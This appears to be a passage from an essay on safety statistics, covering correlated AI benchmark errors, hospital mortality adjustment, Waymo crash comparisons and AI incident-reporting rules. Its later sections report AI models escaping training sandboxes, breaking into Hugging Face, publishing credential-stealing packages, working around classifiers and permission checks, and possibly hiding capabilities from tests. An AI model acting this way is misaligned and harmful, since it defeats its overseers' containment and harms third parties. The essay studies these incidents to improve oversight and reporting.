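The correction can be very large in tests of AI. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions derived from each underlying rule. A model that got one question right usually got the others from the same rule right, with an average correlation of 0.90. The full set of questions was therefore equivalent to about 130 independent ones, and correcting for this widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Once the analysis counted each rule as one observation, none of the four closest comparisons between leading models showed a statistically significant difference.

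Asking a model the same question again helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven fairly small models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On the easier of two sets, the ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. They estimate that no number of repetitions would have given more information than two independent verdicts.

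Something similar could happen with a chatbot in public use. Suppose it answers 100,000 questions about 500 different complaints, 200 on each, and the correlation within a complaint is 0.5. The effective sample size is 995. If none of the answers did harm, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the rate of harm of about one in 330, rather than the one in 33,000 calculated from the raw count. This is only a rough guide, since Kaur warns that an exact bound has to model the correlation directly. Another 100,000 questions about the same complaints would raise the effective sample size only to 998, while 100,000 questions about 500 new complaints would double it to 1,990.

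If people will only ever ask about those 500 complaints, in the same proportions, the overseer doesn't need the correction, because the 100,000 answers are excellent evidence of how often the chatbot will do harm. The correction is for judging how the chatbot will handle other complaints, which usually matters more for a new model that people keep finding new uses for.

Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more, even if different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*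 (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Some wrong answers also tempt people, so part of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models. But the agreement still makes a second model less useful as a check on the first. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it would have made the same ones.

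### Catastrophes that have never happened

A record without catastrophes, however long, is weak evidence that none will happen. After a billion conversations without one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three per billion, so three catastrophes in the next billion conversations would be consistent with the record. A service that handles a billion conversations a day could have all three in one day. A longer record lowers the bound per conversation, but even one catastrophe is intolerable, and a growing service has more conversations in which one could happen.

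The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the record. Most people ask a chatbot about things like rashes and tax returns, and an overseer can learn almost nothing from a billion such questions about what it would do for someone building a weapon. In Kaur's mathematical version, if harm occurs only with certain requests, and those are almost absent from the sample but common in some later use, then a clean sample sets no upper limit on the harm in that later use. An overseer has to argue separately that the later use resembles the sample. Deliberate misuse is unlikely to resemble it, because attackers look for requests that work and repeat them.

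For this kind of risk, evaluators therefore do better to search for the failure than to count ordinary conversations. In an invented example from Kaur, a team of attackers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. On a fixed list of prompts, the dangerous model would give a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one once in 2,000. One failed attack by the team is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to the listed prompts.

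Kaur suggests measuring the first of those success rates by attacking a model known to have the dangerous ability. She reports that developers often build such models but almost never publish how often the attack worked. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a failed attack means that the model is safe or that the attackers weren't very good. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than calculated if the model recognises the test and hides what it can do.

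## Adjusting results for differences in risk

A larger sample makes a comparison more precise, but not fairer. A hospital that takes sicker patients than another will probably have a higher death rate, however large the sample. Risk adjustment is meant to correct for this by comparing each hospital's deaths with the number predicted from its own patients' risks.

### From each patient's risk to a ratio

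Statisticians start by fitting a model to the records of many hospitals. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, describe the Dutch version, which used about four million admissions and a separate model for each of 50 groups of diagnoses. The models took account of patients' age, sex, other illnesses and social deprivation, and whether the admission was urgent. They had this form, called logistic regression:

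ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is a patient's chance of dying in hospital, the x's are the risk factors, and a and the b's are the numbers that best fit the recorded deaths. Suppose that for some illness a is −6, each year of age adds 0.04 and an urgent admission adds 1. A 75-year-old admitted urgently scores −6 + 3 + 1 = −2, which corresponds to a 12% risk of death. A 50-year-old with a planned admission scores −4, a risk of about 2%.

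Adding up the risks of all a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths. The standardised mortality ratio (SMR) is then:

SMR = 100 × observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

Imagine a city hospital and a rural hospital that each admit 1,000 patients. In the city, 800 have a 12% risk and 200 have a 2% risk, so the expected number of deaths is 96 + 4, or 100. If 90 patients die, the SMR is 90. The rural hospital has 200 high-risk patients and 800 low-risk ones, so it should expect 24 + 16, or 40 deaths. If 50 die, its SMR is 125. The city hospital's raw death rate is 9% and the rural hospital's is 5%, yet the city hospital did better than expected for its patients and the rural hospital did worse. (Luck could still explain the result, since a rural hospital of average quality would have between about 28 and 52 deaths in 19 years out of 20.)

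Adjusting for risk can change which hospitals appear to perform poorly. *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance* compared Dutch hospitals on deaths within 30 days of a hip fracture. Nine hospitals had unusually high death rates before adjustment and eight did afterwards, but only three were in both groups.

### What the model leaves out

A model can only adjust for risks that someone has identified and measured accurately, so the difference that remains after adjustment also includes the effects of risks that nobody recorded. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, call the assumption that this difference must come from the quality of care the "case-mix adjustment fallacy".

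After the English family doctor Harold Shipman turned out to have murdered many patients, researchers looked for other doctors with unusually high death rates. They found eleven whose adjusted rates were comparable to Shipman's. Their rates were high because they had many patients in nursing homes, which the adjustment did not account for.

In *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, Mohammed and Stevens (2013) investigated a hospital in Telford whose SMR rose from 105 to 130 in a year. The number of deaths had hardly changed, so the expected number must have fallen by about a fifth. Patients were no younger and were staying longer, which doesn't suggest they were healthier. But staff were recording fewer illnesses for each patient, so the model treated the patients as healthier. Mohammed and Stevens could not say how much of the rise this explained.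 An internal review of patients' notes at the trust that ran the hospital had found no significant concerns about the quality of care.

### When adjustment adds bias

Adjustment can also make a comparison less fair than one based on raw figures. This happens when a risk factor is more dangerous in one place than another but the model gives it the same weight everywhere, an error that Lilford and Pronovost call the constant risk fallacy. If diabetes is a stronger predictor of death in Glasgow than in Four Oaks, a suburb of Birmingham, a model that applies the average effect to both places will underestimate deaths among diabetics in Glasgow and overestimate them in Four Oaks.

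Pouw and colleagues give an example of two hospitals that provide the same quality of care. At both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of other patients die. The national model predicts 6% for urgent patients and 2% for the others. Perhaps both hospitals admit many mild cases as urgent.

| | Hospital with few urgent patients | Hospital with many urgent patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 1,000, of whom 30 die | 4,000, of whom 120 die |
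| Other patients | 4,000, of whom 160 die | 1,000, of whom 40 die |
| Observed deaths | 190 | 160 |
| Expected deaths | 140 | 260 |
| SMR | 136 | 61.5 |

Before adjustment, the first hospital's death rate is 3.8% and the second's is 3.2%. After adjustment, the first hospital's standardized mortality ratio is more than double the second's, although a patient of either type would have the same chance of survival at both hospitals.

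Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) proved in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* that this problem is general. An SMR is meant to remove the effect of case mix but still depends on it, and a hospital with a lower death rate in every group of patients can have the worse SMR. If the first hospital in the table cut its death rates to 2.9% and 3.9%, it would be safer than the second for every group of patients, but its SMR would still be 132.

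Direct standardisation avoids this by applying each hospital's own death rates to the same imaginary set of patients. In the example, it gives both hospitals a score of 100. But every hospital needs enough patients of every type, and with several risk factors, some groups will have five patients or none, so hospital statistics generally use the SMR.

Another way to reduce the problem is to choose risk factors that mean the same thing everywhere. One hospital might record an unconscious stroke patient as having had a stroke, while another records an identical patient as having fainted, and the model would give the two patients different risks. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* uses this example to argue for adjusting by blood test results and vital signs, which depend less on how a hospital labels its patients.

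In practice the distortion may be small. When Pouw and colleagues recalculated the SMRs of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients, the largest change was 5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the groups that were significantly better or worse than expected.

*Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* (Van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner, 2011) found a larger effect at six Dutch hospitals. Patients admitted only once in five years had an SMR of 127, while those admitted more than 20 times had an SMR of 35. Part of this gap arises because patients must survive their first 20 stays to be admitted a 21st time. But the model also adds to the expected deaths at every admission, so a hospital that spreads treatment over many short stays can look safer than one that provides it in a single stay. The hospital with the most readmissions per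 patient had the lowest SMR of the six (65), and one of the two with the fewest had the highest (114).

### How many deaths better care could prevent

Even perfect risk adjustment would leave a problem, because most people who die in hospital would have died anyway. Lilford and Pronovost estimated that about one hospital death in 20 is preventable. If an average hospital prevented all of these deaths, its standardised mortality ratio (SMR) would fall only from 100 to 95, whereas SMRs varied by about 60% across British hospitals.

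In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) tested whether hospitals with high SMRs have more avoidable deaths. Experienced doctors reviewed the records of 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of 34 English trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals). They judged that 3.6% of the 3,400 deaths were more likely than not avoidable. Trusts with an SMR ten points higher had an avoidable share only 0.3 percentage points higher on average, with a plausible range from 0.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher.

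This relationship is weak. Suppose a hospital with an SMR of 100 has 1,000 deaths a year, of which 36 are avoidable. With an SMR of 110, it would have 1,100 deaths. Hogan and colleagues' estimate implies that about 43 of these would be avoidable, compared with 136 if poor care caused all the extra deaths. An inspector who blamed poor care for all 100 extra deaths would therefore be wrong about more than 90 of them.

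The reviewers' judgments were also imperfect. Two reviewers judging the same case agreed only moderately, which could have made a real relationship harder to detect. On the other hand, reviewers could easily have looked up a trust's SMR, and knowing it was high might have made them more critical of that trust. That would have made the relationship look stronger than it was.

An earlier review, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates…* (Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford, 2007), found a similarly loose connection. It covered 36 studies, which made 51 comparisons between risk-adjusted mortality and quality of care. Better care went with lower mortality in 26 comparisons and with higher mortality in nine, and the other 16 showed no correlation. If the two were unrelated, we would expect roughly equal numbers in each direction, so the imbalance suggests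 a real link (although some of the studies used the same data, and three of the 26 results depended on a single unusual hospital). But the link is too unreliable for judging an individual hospital.

### The case for watching death rates

The best-known example supporting the use of mortality figures is Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust. Its high death rate prompted the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, to investigate, and further reviews and an inquiry followed. Defenders of SMRs can point out that the figures led investigators to a hospital with real problems.

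Lilford and Pronovost objected that investigators might have found equally bad care at other hospitals if they had searched as hard as they did at Mid Staffordshire. The hospital was not unusual in the national survey of patients' opinions. Lilford and Pronovost did not say it was blameless, but they rejected the claim that poor care there had caused 400 excess deaths, because that number came from the SMR. They considered a public investigation a punishment in itself, so they thought a regulator needs a fair reason to choose one hospital over another.

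In 2013, after a second report on Mid Staffordshire, the Keogh review used SMRs to choose 14 trusts for close examination. Each trust had a higher SMR than expected for two years running on at least one of two standard versions of the measure. The review also recommended research into whether high ratios reflect avoidable deaths, and Hogan and colleagues carried out their larger study in response.

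Whether this is a sensible way to choose hospitals depends on the alternative. Pitches and colleagues cite a model in which a tenth of hospitals give poor care, and a quarter of deaths at those hospitals are preventable, compared with 5% elsewhere. In that model, a regulator that flagged hospitals with high mortality would find 35% of the bad ones, and 52% of those it flagged would be bad. In a country with 1,000 hospitals, it would flag about 67 and find 35 of the 100 bad ones. If it chose 67 at random, it would find about seven.

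That is a good reason to look first at hospitals with high death rates, if the regulator has no better information. It is a poor reason to punish them before looking, since nearly half would not be bad hospitals, and an even worse reason to trust the others, since they would include 65 bad ones. The contrast between good and bad hospitals is also very sharp in the model. Hogan and colleagues found that the share of deaths that were avoidable varied relatively little between trusts, which would make the real figures less favourable.

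Mortality is a better measure of a surgeon's performance in dangerous operations that depend heavily on technical skill, because the surgeon's mistakes cause a larger share of the deaths. Lilford and Pronovost give heart surgery and blood transfusions to babies in the womb as examples. They add that mortality becomes less useful as the worst surgeons improve or stop operating, because chance then accounts for more of the remaining variation. Hogan and colleagues similarly recommend keeping SMRs for conditions that kill a large share of patients and for which good clinical data exist.

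### Whether to adjust for poverty

Adjusting for age is uncontroversial because doctors can't change a patient's age. Adjusting for poverty is harder because poverty affects people's health in ways a clinic can't control, such as through bad housing, but a clinic may also give its poor patients worse care.

Lipska, Altaf and colleagues (2023), in *Adjustment for Social Risk Factors in a Measure of Clinician Quality*, describe how this dispute arose over a measure they were designing for Medicare. The measure counts unplanned hospital admissions among older people with at least two chronic conditions, and it affects clinicians' pay. They cite Nerenz and colleagues, who argue that when there are valid arguments on both sides, the default should be to adjust for social risk, because this is fairer to clinicians. Jaffery and Safran argue that outcome measures should never be adjusted for social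 risk, because the adjustment can perpetuate inequality. They would adjust the payments instead.

Without adjustment for poverty, a good clinic in a poor district could lose money for serving people whom other clinics avoid. But if the adjustment allows for 10% more admissions among poor patients, a clinic that has 10% more because it neglects them will look average.

Among the 4.66 million patients in the data, those with incomes low enough to qualify for Medicaid, another public insurance programme, had 44% more admissions than the rest. After Lipska and colleagues adjusted for age and 47 measures of illness and frailty, the gap fell to 11%. Most of the apparent effect of poverty therefore overlapped with poor health, which the measure already adjusted for.

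Medicare decided to adjust for living in a deprived neighbourhood and for a local shortage of specialists, but not for whether the patient was on Medicaid. This was partly because clinicians might be able to reduce some of the risk to patients on Medicaid, and partly because Medicare already paid a bonus to clinicians who treated many of them. Adding Medicaid status to the model would have moved 14.4% of clinicians up or down by a tenth of the ranking, and hardly any by more. The choice could matter more where the remaining gap is larger. Jaffery and Safran's approach seems better when the payer can afford it, because it pays clinics extra for harder work without hiding how their poor patients fare.

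### Crashes per mile

Reports of harm from AI systems raise the same problems, often in a more basic form. A widely used system will appear in more incident reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer, so the number of reports has to be divided by a measure of use, such as miles driven or conversations. The resulting rate also needs a comparison group, because some harm would have occurred without the system.

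Driverless cars have the best data, but even that data has gaps. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal road safety agency, but not how far the cars drive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted crashes between 2021 and 2024 serious enough that someone might have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes without a human driver, and those of its rival Cruise had 41. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles. Without a comparable mileage figure for Cruise, nobody can tell from these counts which company's cars were safer.

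Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in a way that closely resembles an SMR. It starts with police records of crashes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles people drove there. It then corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Finally, it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas. The result is the number of crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places.

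At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,020 in their 271.3 million driverless miles. They had about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference.

The human benchmark depends heavily on the method. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only part of the gap. Waymo's weighting towards busier streets probably explains much of the rest, though the two studies also cover different years and areas.

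Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by lowering Waymo's crash rate instead of raising the human one. They read the descriptions of 736 driverless-car crashes and removed those that a reasonable person would not have reported. They found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For crashes of all severities, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. Their judgments about which crashes to remove were subjective, but it is reassuring that an outside group using different assumptions reached a similar figure for injuries.

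Some of the benefit comes from empty cars, since nearly half of Waymo's cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. But Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. That comparison also doesn't correct for unreported human crashes, so neither the empty cars nor the correction can explain most of the improvement. Other differences remain. For example, the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and Waymo's results come from cities without much snow.

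Critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver, since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, a 2026 article in Streetsblog, argues that being safer than human drivers is not good enough. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman would prefer a comparison with a "careful and competent" driver. Nobody has reliable figures for how far such people drive, so their crash rate is hard to estimate. But even if their rate of injury crashes were half the average, Waymo's would be about 64% lower than theirs.

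The average driver is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but it is far too lenient for an engineer deciding whether a crash should have been avoided. Waymo relies on a safety case, rather than its crash record, to show that its cars are safe enough to release. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that companies report data so inconsistently that there is no common standard for comparing their safety claims.

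### A good average with a specific fault

On November 11, 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the incidents near the construction site. It then paused all freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

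The ban does not contradict the crash figures. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes, so it isn't affected when a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone. Even a comparison that included freeways might not reveal the fault. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone, and that the car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. The fault would raise the car's overall crash rate by only about 1%. That would be too small to notice beside an 82% improvement, but the fault would still put a road worker in the closed lane in danger.

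A regulator therefore has to look at results for particular situations as well as the average. If the fault is in software that every car shares, the regulator also needs to act quickly, because another car could fail in the same way at the next construction zone.

### Comparing two chatbots

No one seems to have published a comparison like Waymo's for medical chatbots, but researchers could compare a general chatbot that many people consult when they are seriously ill with a chatbot in a fitness app whose users mostly ask about sore muscles. The researchers would take 100,000 conversations from each and, with permission, check the users' medical records for harmful delays in treatment.

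| | General chatbot | Fitness chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent problems | 20,000, with 200 delays (1%) | 2,000, with 60 delays (3%) |
| Minor problems | 80,000, with 80 delays (0.1%) | 98,000, with 49 delays (0.05%) |
| All conversations | 280 delays | 109 delays |

The raw count makes the fitness chatbot look much safer. But chatbots have enough users for researchers to adjust for risk by direct standardisation, which is usually impractical for hospitals. If each chatbot handled 10,000 urgent problems and 90,000 minor ones, the general chatbot would have 190 delays and the fitness chatbot would have 345.

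However, the fitness chatbot does better when fewer than about 2.4% of problems are urgent. Only 2% are urgent among the fitness app's actual users, so with them the general chatbot would have 118 delays, compared with 109 for the fitness chatbot. A single adjusted score wouldn't show this, and someone with chest pain needs to know that the fitness chatbot is three times as likely to delay their treatment.

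The researchers could also make the same mistakes as hospital statisticians. A chatbot that asks more questions will uncover more symptoms, so its users will look sicker, much as patients in Telford looked healthier when staff recorded fewer illnesses. To avoid this, urgency should be judged from what the user wrote before the chatbot replied, by people who don't know which chatbot the user consulted. Even then, the same words can carry different risks. "My chest hurts" is usually less worrying from a 25-year-old who has just lifted weights than from a 70-year-old, so the researchers would also need to adjust for age.

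Adjusting for language raises the same problem as adjusting for poverty. If a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in broken English, adjusting for their English would hide the fault. The researchers should publish results for these users separately.

Where they can, developers should assign users to different chatbots at random, as the researchers in Sichuan did with access to a single chatbot. The two groups would then differ only by chance, even in risks that nobody thought to record, so the results would not need adjustment.

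## Results that arrive too late, and incident reporting

Even a fair comparison is of limited use if it arrives after the developer has withdrawn the chatbot. Four delays add up before anyone responds to a bad result: from use to harm, from harm to detection, from detection to report, and from report to action.

### Where the time goes

Several American states publish death rates for heart surgery, so the delays in judging it by its results are easy to measure. One common operation is the coronary bypass, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. The harm being measured comes soon after the operation, because these rates generally count deaths within 30 days. Staff notice each death at once, but they may need years of operations to tell whether a high death rate is more than bad luck.

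Publication then adds more time. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) came out in February 2018, just over two years after the last operation it covered. By then the operations were, on average, about three and a half years old. California was somewhat faster. The California Office of Statewide Health Planning and Development's *Technical Note for the California Report on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (2020), which accompanied results for 2017 and 2018, is dated 20 months after that period ended.

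Acting on results can take another year or more. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a Massachusetts hospital whose death rate was significantly high in several consecutive years. Its heart surgery programme paused to make improvements only after these repeated findings.

OpenAI's delays were far shorter when one of its research models got onto the internet on September 20, 2026. The model was doing a search task in training that should have given it access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and reached a public chatbot. The failure happened during the task, so there was no delay between use and harm. Monitoring flagged the failure within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's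 *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Within a week, OpenAI had published an account and paused all other training of its most capable models.

The company could act this quickly because the failure left traces on its own computers and it could stop the run itself. A medical chatbot's developer sees the advice but usually not what happens to the patient, so harm could go undetected for months, or nobody might ever connect it to the advice.

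### What an old score still predicts

Old results can still be useful if hospitals change slowly. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) examined New York's reports fifteen years after the state launched them. Patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest available report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. If 3% of the second group died, the first group would have about 15 fewer deaths per thousand operations.

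Other studies suggest that a single hospital's results are much less stable. *Association between coronary artery bypass graft center volume and year-to-year outcome variability* (Shang, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) used New York and California reports for 2012 to 2016 to calculate how much each hospital's ratio of observed to expected deaths changed from one year to the next. This ratio is the SMR before it is multiplied by 100. At hospitals with fewer than 111 bypass operations a year, the median change was 0.83, enough to take a hospital from 0.6, which looks excellent, to 1.43, which looks dangerous. At larger hospitals, the median change was 0.49.

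Much of this is probably due to chance. If 2% of patients die on average, a hospital with 100 operations a year should expect two deaths, so one extra death raises its ratio by 0.5. Combining two years of results reduced the median change only from 0.70 to 0.54, and that reduction was not statistically significant. Combined results are also older by the time anyone reads them.

Alexander Sandhu and colleagues measured how much of a hospital's bad year carries over into the next. MedPage Today's *Hospital PCI-Related Death Rates Don't Predict Future Performance* (2019) describes their study of deaths at 67 New York hospitals between 1998 and 2016, after procedures that reopen a blocked heart artery through a thin tube. Hospitals with a mortality ratio of 2.0 one year had a ratio only 0.15 higher the next year than hospitals that had started at 1.0. About 85% of the apparent problem had therefore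 gone within a year, which is less time than New York or California took to publish the bypass results described above.

That figure is hard to reconcile with Jha and Epstein's. If it applied to bypass surgery, hospitals with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 would later differ by only 0.15, which is far less than a factor of two. Bypass results may persist longer because they depend more on the surgeon's skill. The reports may also have become less informative as the worst surgeons left. Jha and Epstein found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to leave practice after each report.

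Patients and insurers responded much less than surgeons did. Good or bad results had no effect on a hospital's or surgeon's market share, and MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* quotes Jha and Epstein as finding no evidence that patients or insurers used the reports to choose between them. Some of the surgeons who left may only have been unlucky. In an editorial on Sandhu's study, the cardiologist Gregory Dehmer warned against judging someone on one bad year, because the next is likely to be better. Once a surgeon has left, the published death rate also doesn't show how well the replacement performs.

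### When the model has been replaced

AI developers replace their models far more often than hospitals replace surgeons, and sometimes do so within two months. A report as delayed as New York's would describe a model that had been out of use for years.

If the successor has the same fault, the delay does far more harm than it would in a hospital. In the earlier example, a fault in ChatGPT harms about 300 people a week. If OpenAI corrected it after a week, it would have harmed about 300 people. After three and a half years, the total would be more than 50,000. Over the same period, a hospital that did 300 bypass operations a year, with one extra death per hundred, would have about ten extra deaths.

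Some harms are also irreversible, no matter how quickly someone detects them. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model), the developer can't get the copy back.

An old result helps predict a successor's behaviour if whatever caused the result is still there. But behaviour can change sharply between versions. In OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond their authority, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never failed, so the older result would have been a very poor forecast. Behaviour can also get worse, as it did in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused certain biological requests.

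Weaknesses in a company's procedures may outlast particular models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI improved its security, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements proved insufficient in September. Two incidents are not many, but an overseer who treated the first as evidence about the company's containment, rather than about particular models, would have been better prepared for the second.

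An overseer should therefore find out what caused an old result before relying on it. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice because of training data that its successor shares, the developer should have to show that the successor doesn't have the same fault. The overseer can repeat the original conversation with the new model in minutes, but should also try variations, because the developer may have trained the model on that exact case.

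### What counts as an incident

Regulators can't run a trial of every model, so they learn about bad results mainly when developers report them. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains.

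These deadlines limit only the delay from detection to report. The definition of an incident can add a much longer delay if developers don't have to report anything until someone gets hurt. In LawAI's account, SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of a frontier model's weights, if it causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
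- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign government stole a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would often have no duty to report it. If someone used it to kill people two years later, the developer's 15 days to report would start only then. The last category of incident doesn't require harm, but LawAI argues that developers can't judge with confidence whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

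When reporting an incident under SB 53, a developer only has to describe it briefly and say when it happened, why the law covers it and whether the model was in internal use. The law does not authorise California's Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation, or to share the report with other developers that may have the same weakness.

LawAI recommends that developers report certain events even if no harm results, including theft of weights, an autonomous cyberattack, and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. People can observe these events, so there is less room to argue about whether the law applies. The rule about circumvention may be too broad, though. Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around classifiers or faulty permission checks when Anthropic's staff used it, and even at a very low rate, a large service could have thousands of such cases a day. The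 law would need to set a minimum severity or let developers report minor cases in bulk.

EU lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition badly because the AI agents that took part, about 700 of them, did no physical damage, and "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects.

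The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, and the code of practice has similar wording. Neither binds companies or courts. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, during the incident. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural reason for a duty to report.

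OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public collection of software, with hundreds of packages. Some of those packages tried to steal users' credentials.

### Reading the count

A company that has reported no incidents may have had none, but it may also have read the definition of an incident narrowly or failed to look for any. Hospital error reports have the same problem, because they depend on staff being willing to write them.

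A hospital where staff trust the managers might have 500 medication errors a year and record 300 of them, a reporting rate of 60%. Another might have 1,000 errors but record only 100, or 10%, because its staff are afraid of blame. The safer hospital would have three times as many reports. If the second hospital's managers convinced staff that nobody would be punished for reporting an error, its count might triple without any change in care.

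An inspector could detect underreporting at a hospital by reading a random sample of patients' records and checking how many of the errors in them were reported. A hospital that reports only serious errors is probably leaving many minor ones unreported, because a death is harder to hide than a wrong dose that did no harm. A regulator could similarly compare an AI developer's incident reports with a sample of its monitoring logs.

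Regulators will also receive fewer reports if they treat each one as an admission of wrongdoing. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not such an admission, and LawAI suggests going further by protecting those who report from sanctions, as aviation does. For California, it also recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that requirement, a developer could keep its count low by not looking for incidents.

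### Near misses and early warnings

Near misses are more common than disasters and let an overseer act sooner. If one escape in a hundred caused serious damage, the other 99 would be near misses. LawAI wants California's developers to report near misses and the EU to clarify that its rules cover near misses that reveal a material increase in risk.

How reassuring a near miss is depends on what prevented the harm. OpenAI's safety case for the September training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Under the plan OpenAI described in August, its new tools were supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff would then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm or pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*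 (2026). In September the alert came in half the permitted time, but the model kept running for about two and three-quarter hours after the breach, when the plan allowed at most one hour. It may have been partly luck that the model reached only a chatbot.

This is much more informative than a record of zero injuries, because it shows which defence worked and which need repair. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company had already paused some training for two weeks over the summer, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The September escape suggests that the first pause had not been enough, but in both cases the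 company slowed down without waiting for someone to get hurt.

Limited use inside a company can also supply a leading indicator. OpenAI describes an internal model, built to work by itself for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways OpenAI's tests had missed. Because few people were using the model and the company was monitoring it, OpenAI could suspend access, write new tests based on what it had seen, and strengthen the safeguards before restoring access. These results came from real work, but early enough to change the system before more people used it.

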